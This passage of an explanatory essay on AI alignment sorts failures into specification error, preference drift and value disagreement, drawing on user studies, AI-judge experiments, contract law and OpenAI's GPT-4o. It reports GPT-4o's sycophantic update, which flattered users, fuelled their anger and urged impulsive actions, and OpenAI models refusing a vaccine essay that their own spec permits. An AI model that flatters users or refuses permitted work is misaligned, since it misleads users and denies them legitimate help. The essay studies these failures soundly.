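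Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a later book also called *The Construction of Preference*, raise the possibility that people construct preferences from cues that mislead them. But a cue can mislead someone only if she ought to have preferred something else, so anyone who claims that a cue misled her needs a standard beyond her own answer.

### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people revise a target while they judged a model's work. The nine participants, who had all built products or company systems with language models, had up to 40 minutes to produce automatic checks for the model's outputs. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, had picked out and described up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants used a tool called EvalGen. Another model suggests criteria, the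 user edits them and marks individual outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match the marks.

Participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but the marking led them to change those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, wanted the model to extract only proper nouns and at first rejected any output that contained something else. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Several participants also went back and changed earlier marks.

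Someone who adds a criterion after seeing a new fault may have had the wish all along and never needed to state it, like Alice, who didn't mention lava because there was none where she trained her robot. Changing "all" to "most" looks more like a change of target, and it brought the target closer to what the model was already doing, but those two participants may never have meant "all" strictly. Another participant, unsure whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." That remark is consistent with either having an undiscovered preference or not having one yet.

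Shankar and colleagues infer that people cannot fully determine their criteria before they judge outputs, and doubt that more time would have changed this. Nine people in one short session can't establish a claim this general. The researchers also supplied the task, so participants had little reason to arrive with firm wishes about it. A hospital that has run waiting lists for decades should know more in advance about what it wants. But the study gives a reason to be careful with written criteria, because even experienced people soon wanted to revise theirs.

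### Asking the same people again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session, over several sessions spanning up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients randomised so that people would not remember the repeated choices. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

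In a study by Keswani and colleagues, participants changed their answer to the same choice between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. The researchers measured consistency as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's most frequent answer.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
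| First person | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B |
| Second person | A, B | A, A | B, A | A, B | A, B |

Both people chose A six times out of ten, so both score 0.6. But the first seems to have changed her mind after the third session, while the second seems undecided or careless.

To look for changes in how people decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers from each session. They then compared what the models from different sessions predicted for 10,000 new pairs of patients, and corrected for chance:

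stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 90% of the pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the score is 0.8. The scores fell as the time between sessions grew, which purely random answers would not explain, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). A model that learns from 60 inconsistent answers will also be unreliable, so some of the apparent change in how people decided may be noise.

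Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure. This gave 147 people who were relatively stable in both their answers and their models, 153 who were unstable in both, and 104 who were stable in only one. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, a change that an AI system ought to follow, or they may have got tired and stopped reading everything, which it ought to ignore. Their choices would look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. Collecting reasons would help, although people can also invent them after the fact.

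Instability also affects a system's measured performance. When Keswani and colleagues trained neural networks on each person's own choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both ways than for people who were stable in both. A developer who saw only the error rate might blame the network, although the people it was imitating had contradicted themselves. These were lay people making hypothetical decisions, and doctors making real ones may be steadier. However, moral views may change more over periods longer than two weeks.

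### Judging with hindsight

If the doctor can't reliably say what she used to want, other people may try to reconstruct it, and they will already know how things turned out. Großmann warns that this can make a charge of misalignment impossible to disprove. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and "intention" may mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. A critic can usually find one of these that a harmful result violated, so "misaligned" becomes an explanation for every failure. Yet a system can cause harm by accident while aligned, or happen to cause none while misaligned.

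His rule against hindsight would prevent this by requiring people to fix the target in advance. It would also stop the verdict from depending on how long the judge waits. A judge who went by results might clear the system that invented the Transformer in 2000, then condemn it decades later.

Großmann borrows the rule from negligence law and cites an experiment that tested whether people can apply it there. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. An operator on duty in winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of such a flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided. The other two heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, after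 the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told both trial groups to consider only what the city knew when it decided. He also warned one of these groups about hindsight and asked it to think of ways events could have turned out differently.

| Group | Students | Favoured hiring an operator, or held the city liable for not hiring one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 25 | 24% |
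| After the flood | 26 | 58% |
| After the flood, with the warning | 25 | 56% |

So most of the students at the trial found the city negligent for a decision that three quarters of those at the hearing would have made. The warning made almost no difference. The Jury Expert describes a similar experiment by Hastie and colleagues (1999) about a railway accident. Of the people who judged in advance, 33% would have stopped the trains, but 67% of those who knew about the accident called the company negligent for running them.

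Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that undergraduates are not typical jurors, and that a trial may invite blame where a planning hearing does not. They also suggest that people may underestimate a danger before it happens. If so, the students who knew about the flood could have judged the risk more accurately, though the city would still have had reason to feel unfairly surprised by their judgment.

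The experiment concerns judgements of risk rather than memories of what somebody wanted, so it supports Großmann's rule only by analogy. Negligence law is also a limited guide. Courts look at what people could have known because they have to decide whether someone was careless, but a specification error need not be anyone's fault. Alice may have had no way to know that her robot would meet lava, but if she didn't want it to drive into lava, her reward function didn't match what she wanted. We can use later events to discover this mismatch, but not to invent a wish she never had.

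An outcome can also be evidence about the past. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for not systematically considering whether an outcome reveals something about the quality of the earlier decision. The doctor's dismay at the list is some evidence of what she wanted before she saw it, though a note written beforehand would be better evidence.

### Three tests

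Someone investigating her complaint could look for such a note, find out whether she objected as soon as she saw the list, or ask her the same question on other days. The table shows the expected results of each test, depending on what happened.

| What happened | Does an earlier record support her? | Did she object at once? | Does she repeat the complaint later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always wanted the months to count | Yes, if she wrote it down | Usually | Usually |
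| She changed her mind before she saw the list | No | Usually | Usually |
| She changed her mind after she saw it | No | No | Usually |
| She formed a view when she saw it | There is no record | Usually | Often |
| She complained by mistake | Probably not | Perhaps | Often not |

A record made beforehand is the best evidence when it covers the case. If the doctor had written that all waiting counts, wherever it took place, there would be little to dispute. But a record can be stricter than its author meant, as the proper-noun rule may have been, so that acceptable outputs count as errors. It can also omit something its author did want. And people may read the same record differently. Two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study had a rule against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore #Nike, while the other wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same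 check, which looked for the symbol and suited only the second.

Immediate rejection mainly helps to rule out a change of mind that came after the output, as when King Midas realised at once that he couldn't eat gold. The table shows that it distinguishes little else, since people also object at once if they changed their minds a year earlier or formed a view a second earlier. Some rejections are also insincere. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice marked an output as bad, without believing that it was, to be consistent with earlier marks. A lack of objection doesn't prove that the objective was right either. The hospital's administrator would be content with the typed formula until a pair of patients exposed its fault.

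Asking the doctor again helps to identify slips, but it mainly shows what she wants now. *Preference construction and preference stability* argues that constructed preferences can be stable. The doctor could form a view on Monday and repeat it from memory for the rest of her career. In the dynamic-reward model, Bob would also answer consistently once the system had finished turning him into a conspiracy theorist. An inconsistent answer is equally poor proof that somebody has no target. Under the doctor's weight of 0.8, the totals of A and B differ by only 0.8 points, compared with 4.2 for D and E, so she could hold firmly to that weight and still sometimes rank B above A.

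Asking her several times before the program runs and several times afterwards would be better. If she gives one steady answer before and a different steady answer after, she has probably changed her mind. But the first round of questions may create the view it was supposed to record. This method also doesn't help with cases that nobody thought to ask about, such as transferred patients.

A complaint is hardest to classify when the doctor makes it at once and never withdraws it, and no record covers the case. She may have had an unspoken wish, or she may have formed a new one. Her earlier reasons can sometimes help decide which. Suppose she told a colleague last year that waiting matters because patients are in pain while they wait. C was in pain during those months whichever hospital had him on its list, so her complaint follows from something she already cared about, and the formula missed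 it. But if she had said only that the list should be fair, her remark would fit either answer, and she may have had no view about transferred patients for the formula to miss.

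## Whether people agree when they sort failures

If the three categories are distinct, people who have the same standard and the same facts should usually sort a failure the same way. Some disagreement wouldn't show that the categories overlap, since radiologists can disagree about an X-ray even though the bone is either broken or intact. But if careful people kept disagreeing, a critic could reasonably doubt that anyone can use the categories. The closest studies are of how people label software problems and how people and AI models judge behaviour by written rules. None uses the three categories, so their evidence is indirect.

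### Bugs that were not bugs

Software projects keep databases of problems, and the person who reports a problem usually labels it as a bug, a request for a new feature or something else. For *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013), Herzig, Just and Zeller spent 725 hours reading 7,401 reports that five open-source projects had marked as fixed. They compared each label with the work developers had done to resolve the problem, and judged 42.6% of the labels wrong. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were not bugs by their definition.

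| What the report was really about | Share of reports filed as bugs |
|---|---|
| Correcting faulty code | 66.2% |
| Improving an existing feature | 9.0% |
| Documentation | 5.1% |
| Adding a new feature | 3.9% |
| Reorganising code | 2.8% |
| Something else | 13.0% |

Herzig and colleagues suspect that the main cause is that people understand "bug" differently. Users, who choose the label, tend to call any problem a bug, including anything that falls short of what they expected. Developers later find out what the problem was but seldom correct the label. Developers also disagree among themselves about what the word means. This explanation is plausible, though the three researchers inferred it from the reports rather than by asking the people who filed them.

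Some of the wrong labels resulted from how the databases were set up. Many databases select "bug" unless the user changes it, and none of those in the study had a label for documentation or for reorganising code. So at least 7.9% of the reports filed as bugs could not have had the right label. In the three projects whose database offered more labels, between 0% and 9% of feature requests had the wrong one, compared with 57% and 60% in the two projects whose database offered fewer. This difference is probably due to the labels available rather than to users' ideas of what a feature is.

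### Agreement by convention

To keep their labels consistent, Herzig and colleagues wrote a fixed set of rules. For example, a request to support a new standard is a feature request, and a report of a crash from a null pointer (a reference to something that isn't there) is a bug. Kim Herzig applied the rules to all 7,401 reports. Sascha Just then applied them to the 3,093 whose labels Herzig thought were wrong, without knowing Herzig's new labels. They disagreed about 340 of these, settled them together and clarified some of the rules as they went.

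The paper gives the agreement between Herzig and Just as 94%, but they disagreed on 340 of 3,093 reports, or 11%, so they agreed on 89%. That is still good for a choice among so many categories. It may slightly overstate how reliable the rules are, because Just saw only reports whose existing labels Herzig had rejected, and could have guessed that those labels were wrong. He did not check the other 4,308, so nobody knows how often he would have disagreed about them.

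Two people can also agree because they follow the same convention. Under the rules, a request to make an existing feature match its specification or documentation counts as an improvement, not a bug. But on the layered account of software, a program that departs from its specification is the standard example of an incorrect program. A careful person who takes that view would sort these reports differently.

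In one case, a user complained that the web server Tomcat ignored a setting. The manual had misspelt the setting's name, and the developers corrected the manual, so the report counts as documentation. If they had instead changed the program to accept the manual's spelling, the report would presumably have counted as an improvement under the rules. The label depends on whether the developers chose to change the manual or the program, even though the mismatch between them is the same.

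Herzig and colleagues accept that other sets of rules are possible and would change their results. They also say that no clear definition separates features from improvements, and they reclassified 26.1% of the reports filed as improvements to new features. But only 3.9% of the reports filed as bugs were requests for new features, and 2.8% of those filed as feature requests were bugs. Filing a feature request as a bug is the mistake most like confusing preference drift with specification error, and by these rules people rarely made it.

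### Grading answers by a written standard

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for cases in which written standards for AI models give poor guidance. They took 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. They also produced versions in which the user strongly favors one of the values. In one request, a user about to face a company board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will cut IT costs by half. The model has to choose between doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice.

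Twelve models from four companies answered over 300,000 such requests, and Zhang and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how far it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 cases, and they differed widely in more than 70,000. Much of this disagreement may have nothing to do with unclear standards, because companies want different things from their models. Two models can give opposite answers while each behaves as its developer intended.

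A better test has all graders apply the same standard. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each read OpenAI's Model Spec and judged whether 5,000 answers by OpenAI models complied with it. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or unclear, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. The last column shows how often each pair would have agreed if both had flagged answers at random at those rates.

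| Graders | Agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 51% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 51% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 54% |

Agreement among the three graders was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Claude was stricter overall, but that doesn't explain all the disagreement. Claude flagged and o3 passed about 22% of the 5,000 answers, while the reverse was true for about 10%.

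In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it found no false statements in it. Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. The graders had the same curriculum and rules but differed over whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues say they verified that most disagreements came from differing interpretations like these rather than from oversight. Their examples support this, but a count by people who had not seen the graders' reasoning would be stronger evidence.

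The requests were hard by design, so a score of 0.42 is weak evidence of how well graders would agree on ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign when all five OpenAI models fail on the same request, especially if their answers differ. All five failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of those that divided the models most. In some cases the rules do seem to conflict. If a user asks for information that could serve research or do harm, refusing may break the rule to assume good intentions, and answering may break a safety rule. When both happen, the fault is in the document, because no response can comply with it.

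But models from one company can also share a fault that does not come from their specification. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. If OpenAI meant that rule to cover vaccines, the document was clear enough and the models did not follow it.

### One rule at a time

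In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five AI models whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations obeyed 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They tested each rule separately to avoid conflicts between rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those 20, in more than 85%. One of the two requires an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The models were probably divided because it's unclear whether an ordinary answer, such as a pasta recipe, indicates such a desire.

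Courts also disagree about how to read statutes, and they limit this disagreement with *canons*, accepted guidelines for interpreting a law. He et al. wrote twelve instructions based on this idea, such as to read a rule narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose. For the five rules that had divided the models most, giving every model the same instruction generally made them agree more, although for some rules only a few of the twelve had an effect.

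They also tried to reword rules. One model judged each case under all twelve instructions, and another revised the rule until the verdicts converged. The measure was *entropy*, which for a choice between two verdicts is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of readings on which the answer complies. D is 0 if all twelve readings give the same verdict, about 0.41 if one dissents and 1 if they split evenly. For the rule that answers must discourage and oppose torture and other cruelty, the average fell from 0.265 to 0.027 once the rule said only that they must not promote or condone it.

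The pasta recipe shows what changed. It clearly obeys the new rule because it doesn't promote torture, but it doesn't oppose torture either. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, and Anthropic would probably prefer the second. But if Anthropic had wanted every answer to oppose torture, the new rule would be a specification error that everybody applies consistently. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements need not match what the rulemaker intended; a rule that forbade every answer, for example, would produce perfect agreement.

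In a follow-up from the same group, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) showed that a single AI judge can contradict its own verdicts. They had six AI models judge conversations against 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, first together and then one by one. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and an assistant said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw all the rules. The judges were nearly always more lenient with the full set. Their verdicts on the rules together contradicted their separate verdicts in roughly 10–30% of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40–80% when there were 57.

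Some of that growth occurs simply because more rules give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge that sees one rule at a time wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will report at least one false violation in 2% of conversations with two rules and in 44% with 57. Not every change of verdict is a mistake, since the other rules can affect how a rule should be read, just as lawyers read a clause in light of the rest of the statute. Liao and colleagues say it is hard to blame either the judges or the rules alone, because training the judge and rewriting the rules both helped.

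### Models are not people

People may agree about whether an answer is a failure even when AI judges disagree. In a test for *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of requirements for AI behaviour, pairs of people and three AI models judged whether answers broke a stated requirement. The two people agreed on whether an answer flattered the user in 90% of 20 cases, and each of the three models agreed with people much less often. The sample is small, but it suggests that people can share a sense of when praise is excessive even if models have trouble applying it.

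People may also fail to follow a standard that is clear enough. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human annotators with three AI models that read the same detailed definitions of harmful requests. The models were unanimous more often in all three categories tested. In 91 conversations the human majority and the model majority disagreed about the user's intent, and the researchers traced these cases to systematic mistakes by the annotators. For instance, some filed a conversation only under "financial harm", although it also met the definition of non-violent crime they had been given.

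Agreement among models can be weak evidence, because models that learned from similar text may share the same habits. A confident verdict from one model is even weaker evidence. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes an insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". A model gave an unqualified yes, but the opposite answer under other prompts.

### Plus and quus

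A philosophical argument suggests that such trouble is unavoidable. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that a rule does not contain instructions for its own application, and any further rule that explains it will need interpreting as well. Saul Kripke developed this into a sceptical puzzle in 1982. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, give a version in which you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 plus 57, and you say 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, where

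x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

By that rule the answer is 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both rules, so your past use of "plus" can't show that you meant addition. If you reply that you were always disposed to answer 125, the sceptic can ask how you know you were disposed to add rather than to quadd. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so what you would say doesn't show what you ought to say.

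The hospital case is a more realistic version of the quus puzzle, since nobody really means quus. Suppose that nobody on the list before patient C had transferred from another hospital. For every earlier patient, time since joining this list was the same as time since joining any list. The hospital's past lists therefore fit both rules, which give different results only when C arrives.

Kripke's answer, as Barman and colleagues report it, is that a new application is correct if it survives a community's practice of correction. A pupil who says that 68 plus 57 is 5 will soon be corrected, and competent adults agree on the sum. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Cass Sunstein both hold a similar view, that rules get their meaning from the accumulated ways people interpret them in different contexts. Hart compares the person who applies a rule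 to the scorer of a game, who applies the scoring rule without making it.

The sceptical argument applies to every word, so it does not threaten the idea of specification error in particular. If it showed that no objective is ever misspecified, it would also show that nobody ever gets a sum wrong. The reply from shared practice is more useful, but it makes correctness depend on there being a practice. Arithmetic has an old and nearly uniform one. "Bug" may have two, one among users and one among developers. Hardly anyone has practice in deciding whether a recipe shows a desire for humanity's benefit, and a model that takes a test is not part of a practice at all. Barman and colleagues point out that it is compared only with a fixed record of past judgements.

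People may also change a rule while thinking they are only applying it. *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* (Badea and Artus, 2021) describes the "flying wedge" in American football, in which players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule forbade it and it worked very well, but it was dangerous and dull, so the sport banned it. Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have known how much they valued skill and flair until the wedge threatened them. They may be right, but the record of the ban would look the same if people had come to value those things only afterwards.

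### Vague wording, careless sorters or no answer

Sorters may disagree because they are careless, because the standard is vague, or because the principal has no definite target for the case. There is some evidence for the first two explanations. The annotators who stopped at one category were careless. In the experiment by He and colleagues, verdicts on the same cases converged after the standard was reworded, which suggests that the original wording was vague. Nobody in these studies asked the principal about the disputed cases, so the studies can't establish that the principal had no definite target. OpenAI, for example, might have had a firm view about the science curriculum and failed to write it down.

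Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, offer a way to separate two kinds of disagreement. They ask several raters whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and combine the answers into a score of 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited or 0.5 for undecided. If xₖ is the score from rater k, x̄ the average, s² the variance and n the number of raters, total disagreement is

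4x̄(1 − x̄) = (4/n) Σₖ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s².

The first term on the right measures indecision within each rater, and the second measures differences between raters. If four raters are all undecided, the total is 1 and comes entirely from the first term. If two firmly say yes and two firmly say no, the total is also 1 but comes entirely from the second. An ordinary agreement rate based on forced yes-or-no answers could be the same in both cases.

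This still doesn't distinguish a vague text from a missing target. Either could leave raters undecided or divided, so a study would have to combine several checks.

| Reason for disagreement | The same sorter, asked again | More training and time | The principal, asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless sorters | Often gives another answer | Agreement rises | Gives a steady answer |
| Vague wording | May be steady | Little change | Gives a steady answer that the text fails to convey |
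| No definite target | May be steady | Little change | Has no answer, or changes it with the question |

Researchers could collect real failures of one system and name a principal and a date, such as the head doctor on the day the program ran. Before anyone sorted the failures, the researchers would ask her about each case on several days, in different words, and note where her answers stayed the same. Because these questions might create the views they are meant to record, the researchers would also need invented principals. They could write a complete formula for one and a formula that leaves one point open for another, then show sorters the same short summary of both.

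The sorters would include users, developers and outsiders. One group would get only the names of the three categories. A second would also get the definitions, the principal's name and the date. A third would get all of that plus her rulings on similar cases. Everyone could answer that the standard doesn't settle a case. A few planted cases with obvious answers, such as the doctor's swapped weights, would show who wasn't paying attention, and the sorters would see some cases again a week later.

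If the second group agreed much more than the first, much of the original disagreement would have come from people judging by different targets without noticing. If trained sorters agreed where the doctor had been steady and disagreed only where she had not, the categories would be usable and the disagreements would show real gaps in what she wanted. The researchers can use the invented principals to detect a false success. If sorters confidently agreed about a point that the researchers had left open, they would be following a convention of their own, and their agreement elsewhere would be weaker evidence that they had understood the principal.

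## What depends on the label

An experiment like that would take months, and the hospital has to do something about its formula in the meantime. What the hospital calls the failure affects who has to approve a change to the weights and what happens to past lists, even though the programmer can make the change in a minute whatever the reason. For example, three hospitals might each raise the weight for urgency from 0.4 to 0.6 for different reasons.

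| Why the weight changes | Remedy | Who has to agree | Past lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor always wanted 0.6, and the programmer typed the two weights in the wrong order | Repair | Nobody, since the target is the same | Need checking, because some patients may have waited too long by mistake |
| The administrator wanted 0.4, the doctor wanted 0.8, and they compromise | Negotiation, or a decision by someone entitled to make it | Both of them, or whoever has the final say | Right by the administrator's target, wrong by the doctor's wherever the order differs |
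| The doctor wanted 0.4 last year and wants 0.6 now | An update | The doctor, and perhaps patients who joined under the old rule | Right when the hospital made them |

A wrong label leads to the wrong remedy. If the first hospital treats its typing mistake as a dispute, the doctor may have to negotiate for a weight she already had the authority to set. If the second treats its dispute as a typing mistake, the programmer overrules the administrator without a meeting. If the third also treats its case as a typing mistake, it apologises to patients for lists that were correct.

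### How courts separate similar cases

English courts can *rectify* a document, or correct its wording, if it fails to record what both parties intended. In one important case, a holding company called FSHC had agreed to provide security for a corporate acquisition in 2012. According to Mondaq's *Fshc Group Holdings Ltd v Glas Trust Corporation Ltd*, FSHC's lawyers noticed in 2016 that a very small piece of the security was missing, and FSHC signed two deeds to supply it. But the deeds also imposed other onerous obligations. FSHC asked for a correction, and the Court of Appeal upheld it in 2019.

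Under the test described in RPC's *Rectification of contracts* (2019), a law firm's note on the case, the parties must have had the same intention and also shown it through an "outward expression of accord". The second requirement doesn't apply if the document fails to carry out an earlier contract. CMS's *Court of Appeal lays down new test for rectification of contracts* explains that the court departed from an earlier remark by Lord Hoffmann, who would have asked what an impartial observer would conclude the parties intended.

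This is the closest legal counterpart to repairing a specification error. A single principal can have a target without anyone else's agreement, so the doctor's formula could be wrong even if she never told anyone what she wanted. Still, the requirement of an outward expression is useful because it makes inventing an intention afterwards harder.

The parties to a faulty contract can also amend it themselves, but Addleshaw Goddard's *Mistakes in contracts* points out that both must agree there was a mistake. Rectification is retroactive, as if the parties had signed the right words in the first place, whereas an ordinary amendment usually changes only what they owe from then on.

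There is nothing to correct if the parties never meant the same thing. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (Court of Exchequer, 1864), a seller sued buyers for refusing cotton that was "to arrive ex Peerless" from Bombay. Two ships called Peerless had sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship, and the seller had only cotton from the December ship to offer. The seller argued that this was no defence even if true, but the court held that it was a defence.

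The case note *Raffles v Wichelhaus and Another* draws the principle that there is no contract if the words can't reasonably be understood in either party's sense. But the judges gave no reasons, as LegalFly's *Case Summary* observes, and the idea that the parties had never agreed comes from the buyers' lawyer. Even on the usual reading of the case, disagreement about what the words mean doesn't by itself void a contract. If one party's interpretation is more reasonable, it can prevail, much as a rule giving the doctor the final say would settle a dispute with the administrator.

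The comparison is weak in two ways. The buyer and seller thought they had agreed, while the doctor and the administrator may know that they want different things. The hospital also still needs a waiting list if no target is agreed, whereas a court can leave the cotton with its seller.

Courts sometimes release people from a contract when circumstances change. In the English case Taylor v Caldwell (1863), a music hall burned down before the concerts it had been hired for, and the court excused both sides. German law also lets courts adjust the terms in some cases. But neither system releases a buyer who no longer wants the cotton he agreed to buy. He has to take it, pay damages or persuade the seller to release him. Contract law therefore has no close match for preference drift. A doctor who changes her mind can normally update the program, since a program has no right to keep its old objective,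 though people who have come to rely on it may have a claim to notice of the change.

### Contracts with gaps

Contracts can also fail because they are incomplete, which is neither a drafting mistake nor a dispute. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably didn't intend the seller to deliver if a hurricane destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses this example to compare reward functions with contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and a court can't check some of the things that matter. Designers of reward functions have similar problems, so Hadfield-Menell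 and Hadfield consider misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Some gaps are deliberate. The parties to a contract may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or they may leave a court to fill the gap. A developer can likewise plan to revise a reward function after seeing how the system behaves. It would be odd to call such a gap a mistake at the outset, although the developer can misjudge the harm the system may do before the revision.

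People fill many gaps in contracts without going to court. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, it knocks the vase over, because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around the vase. She knows her employer could charge her for the damage, others might refuse to hire her, and she'd feel guilty. Her contract includes *implied terms*, which come from law and custom rather than from its wording. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need to learn to predict what a community would count as wrong.

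Whether it is acceptable to break the vase depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need to treat injured patients, breaking the vase may be fine. If those patients also believe that breaking it will anger the gods, the answer is less clear.

Implied terms could settle some cases that a principal never considered, such as patient C's months at another hospital. If every hospital in the region counts such months, the head doctor probably took on that rule when she adopted a waiting list, and the formula omits an implied term. If hospitals differ, custom doesn't settle the case. It also doesn't settle many questions about chatbots, which are too new to have much established custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also define misalignment as a departure from the true welfare of "relevant humans", so even with their comparison, somebody must still decide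 who is relevant.

### A flattering update

Each of the three labels is plausible at some point in the history of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, from May 2024 to August 2025, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete.

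OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If the primary signal has weight w and the ratings have weight 1 − w, the honest reply scores 4 + 4w and the flattering one 9 − 4w. The honest reply scores higher only if w is above 0.625. At w = 0.8, it leads by 7.2 to 5.8. A change that lowers w to 0.7 leaves the honest reply ahead by 6.8 to 6.2, but a second change of the same size lowers w to 0.6 and puts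 the flattering reply ahead by 6.6 to 6.4. Either change alone would leave the honest reply ahead, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

There is good evidence that this was a specification error, judged by OpenAI's own target. The company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before people complained. The training signals are also a plausible cause, though the account of them comes from OpenAI itself and omits the actual weights and the detailed test results.

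OpenAI did choose to launch the model, however. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But its other evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. OpenAI hadn't decided that flattery was good, but it chose to trust the users over those testers, which it later called "the wrong call".

Users who liked the update may have wanted a more agreeable model than OpenAI did, so their approval is some evidence of a value disagreement. But a person can enjoy a flattering reply without wanting an assistant that flatters her for years. OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If so, the ratings may have been a poor proxy for what the users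 themselves wanted. To find out, OpenAI would have had to ask them about the model's general behaviour, and neither of its statements reports that it did.

### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The retirement surprised even close observers such as the programmer Willison (2025), who wrote *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Many users protested, some of whom had lost a tool they worked with and others a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

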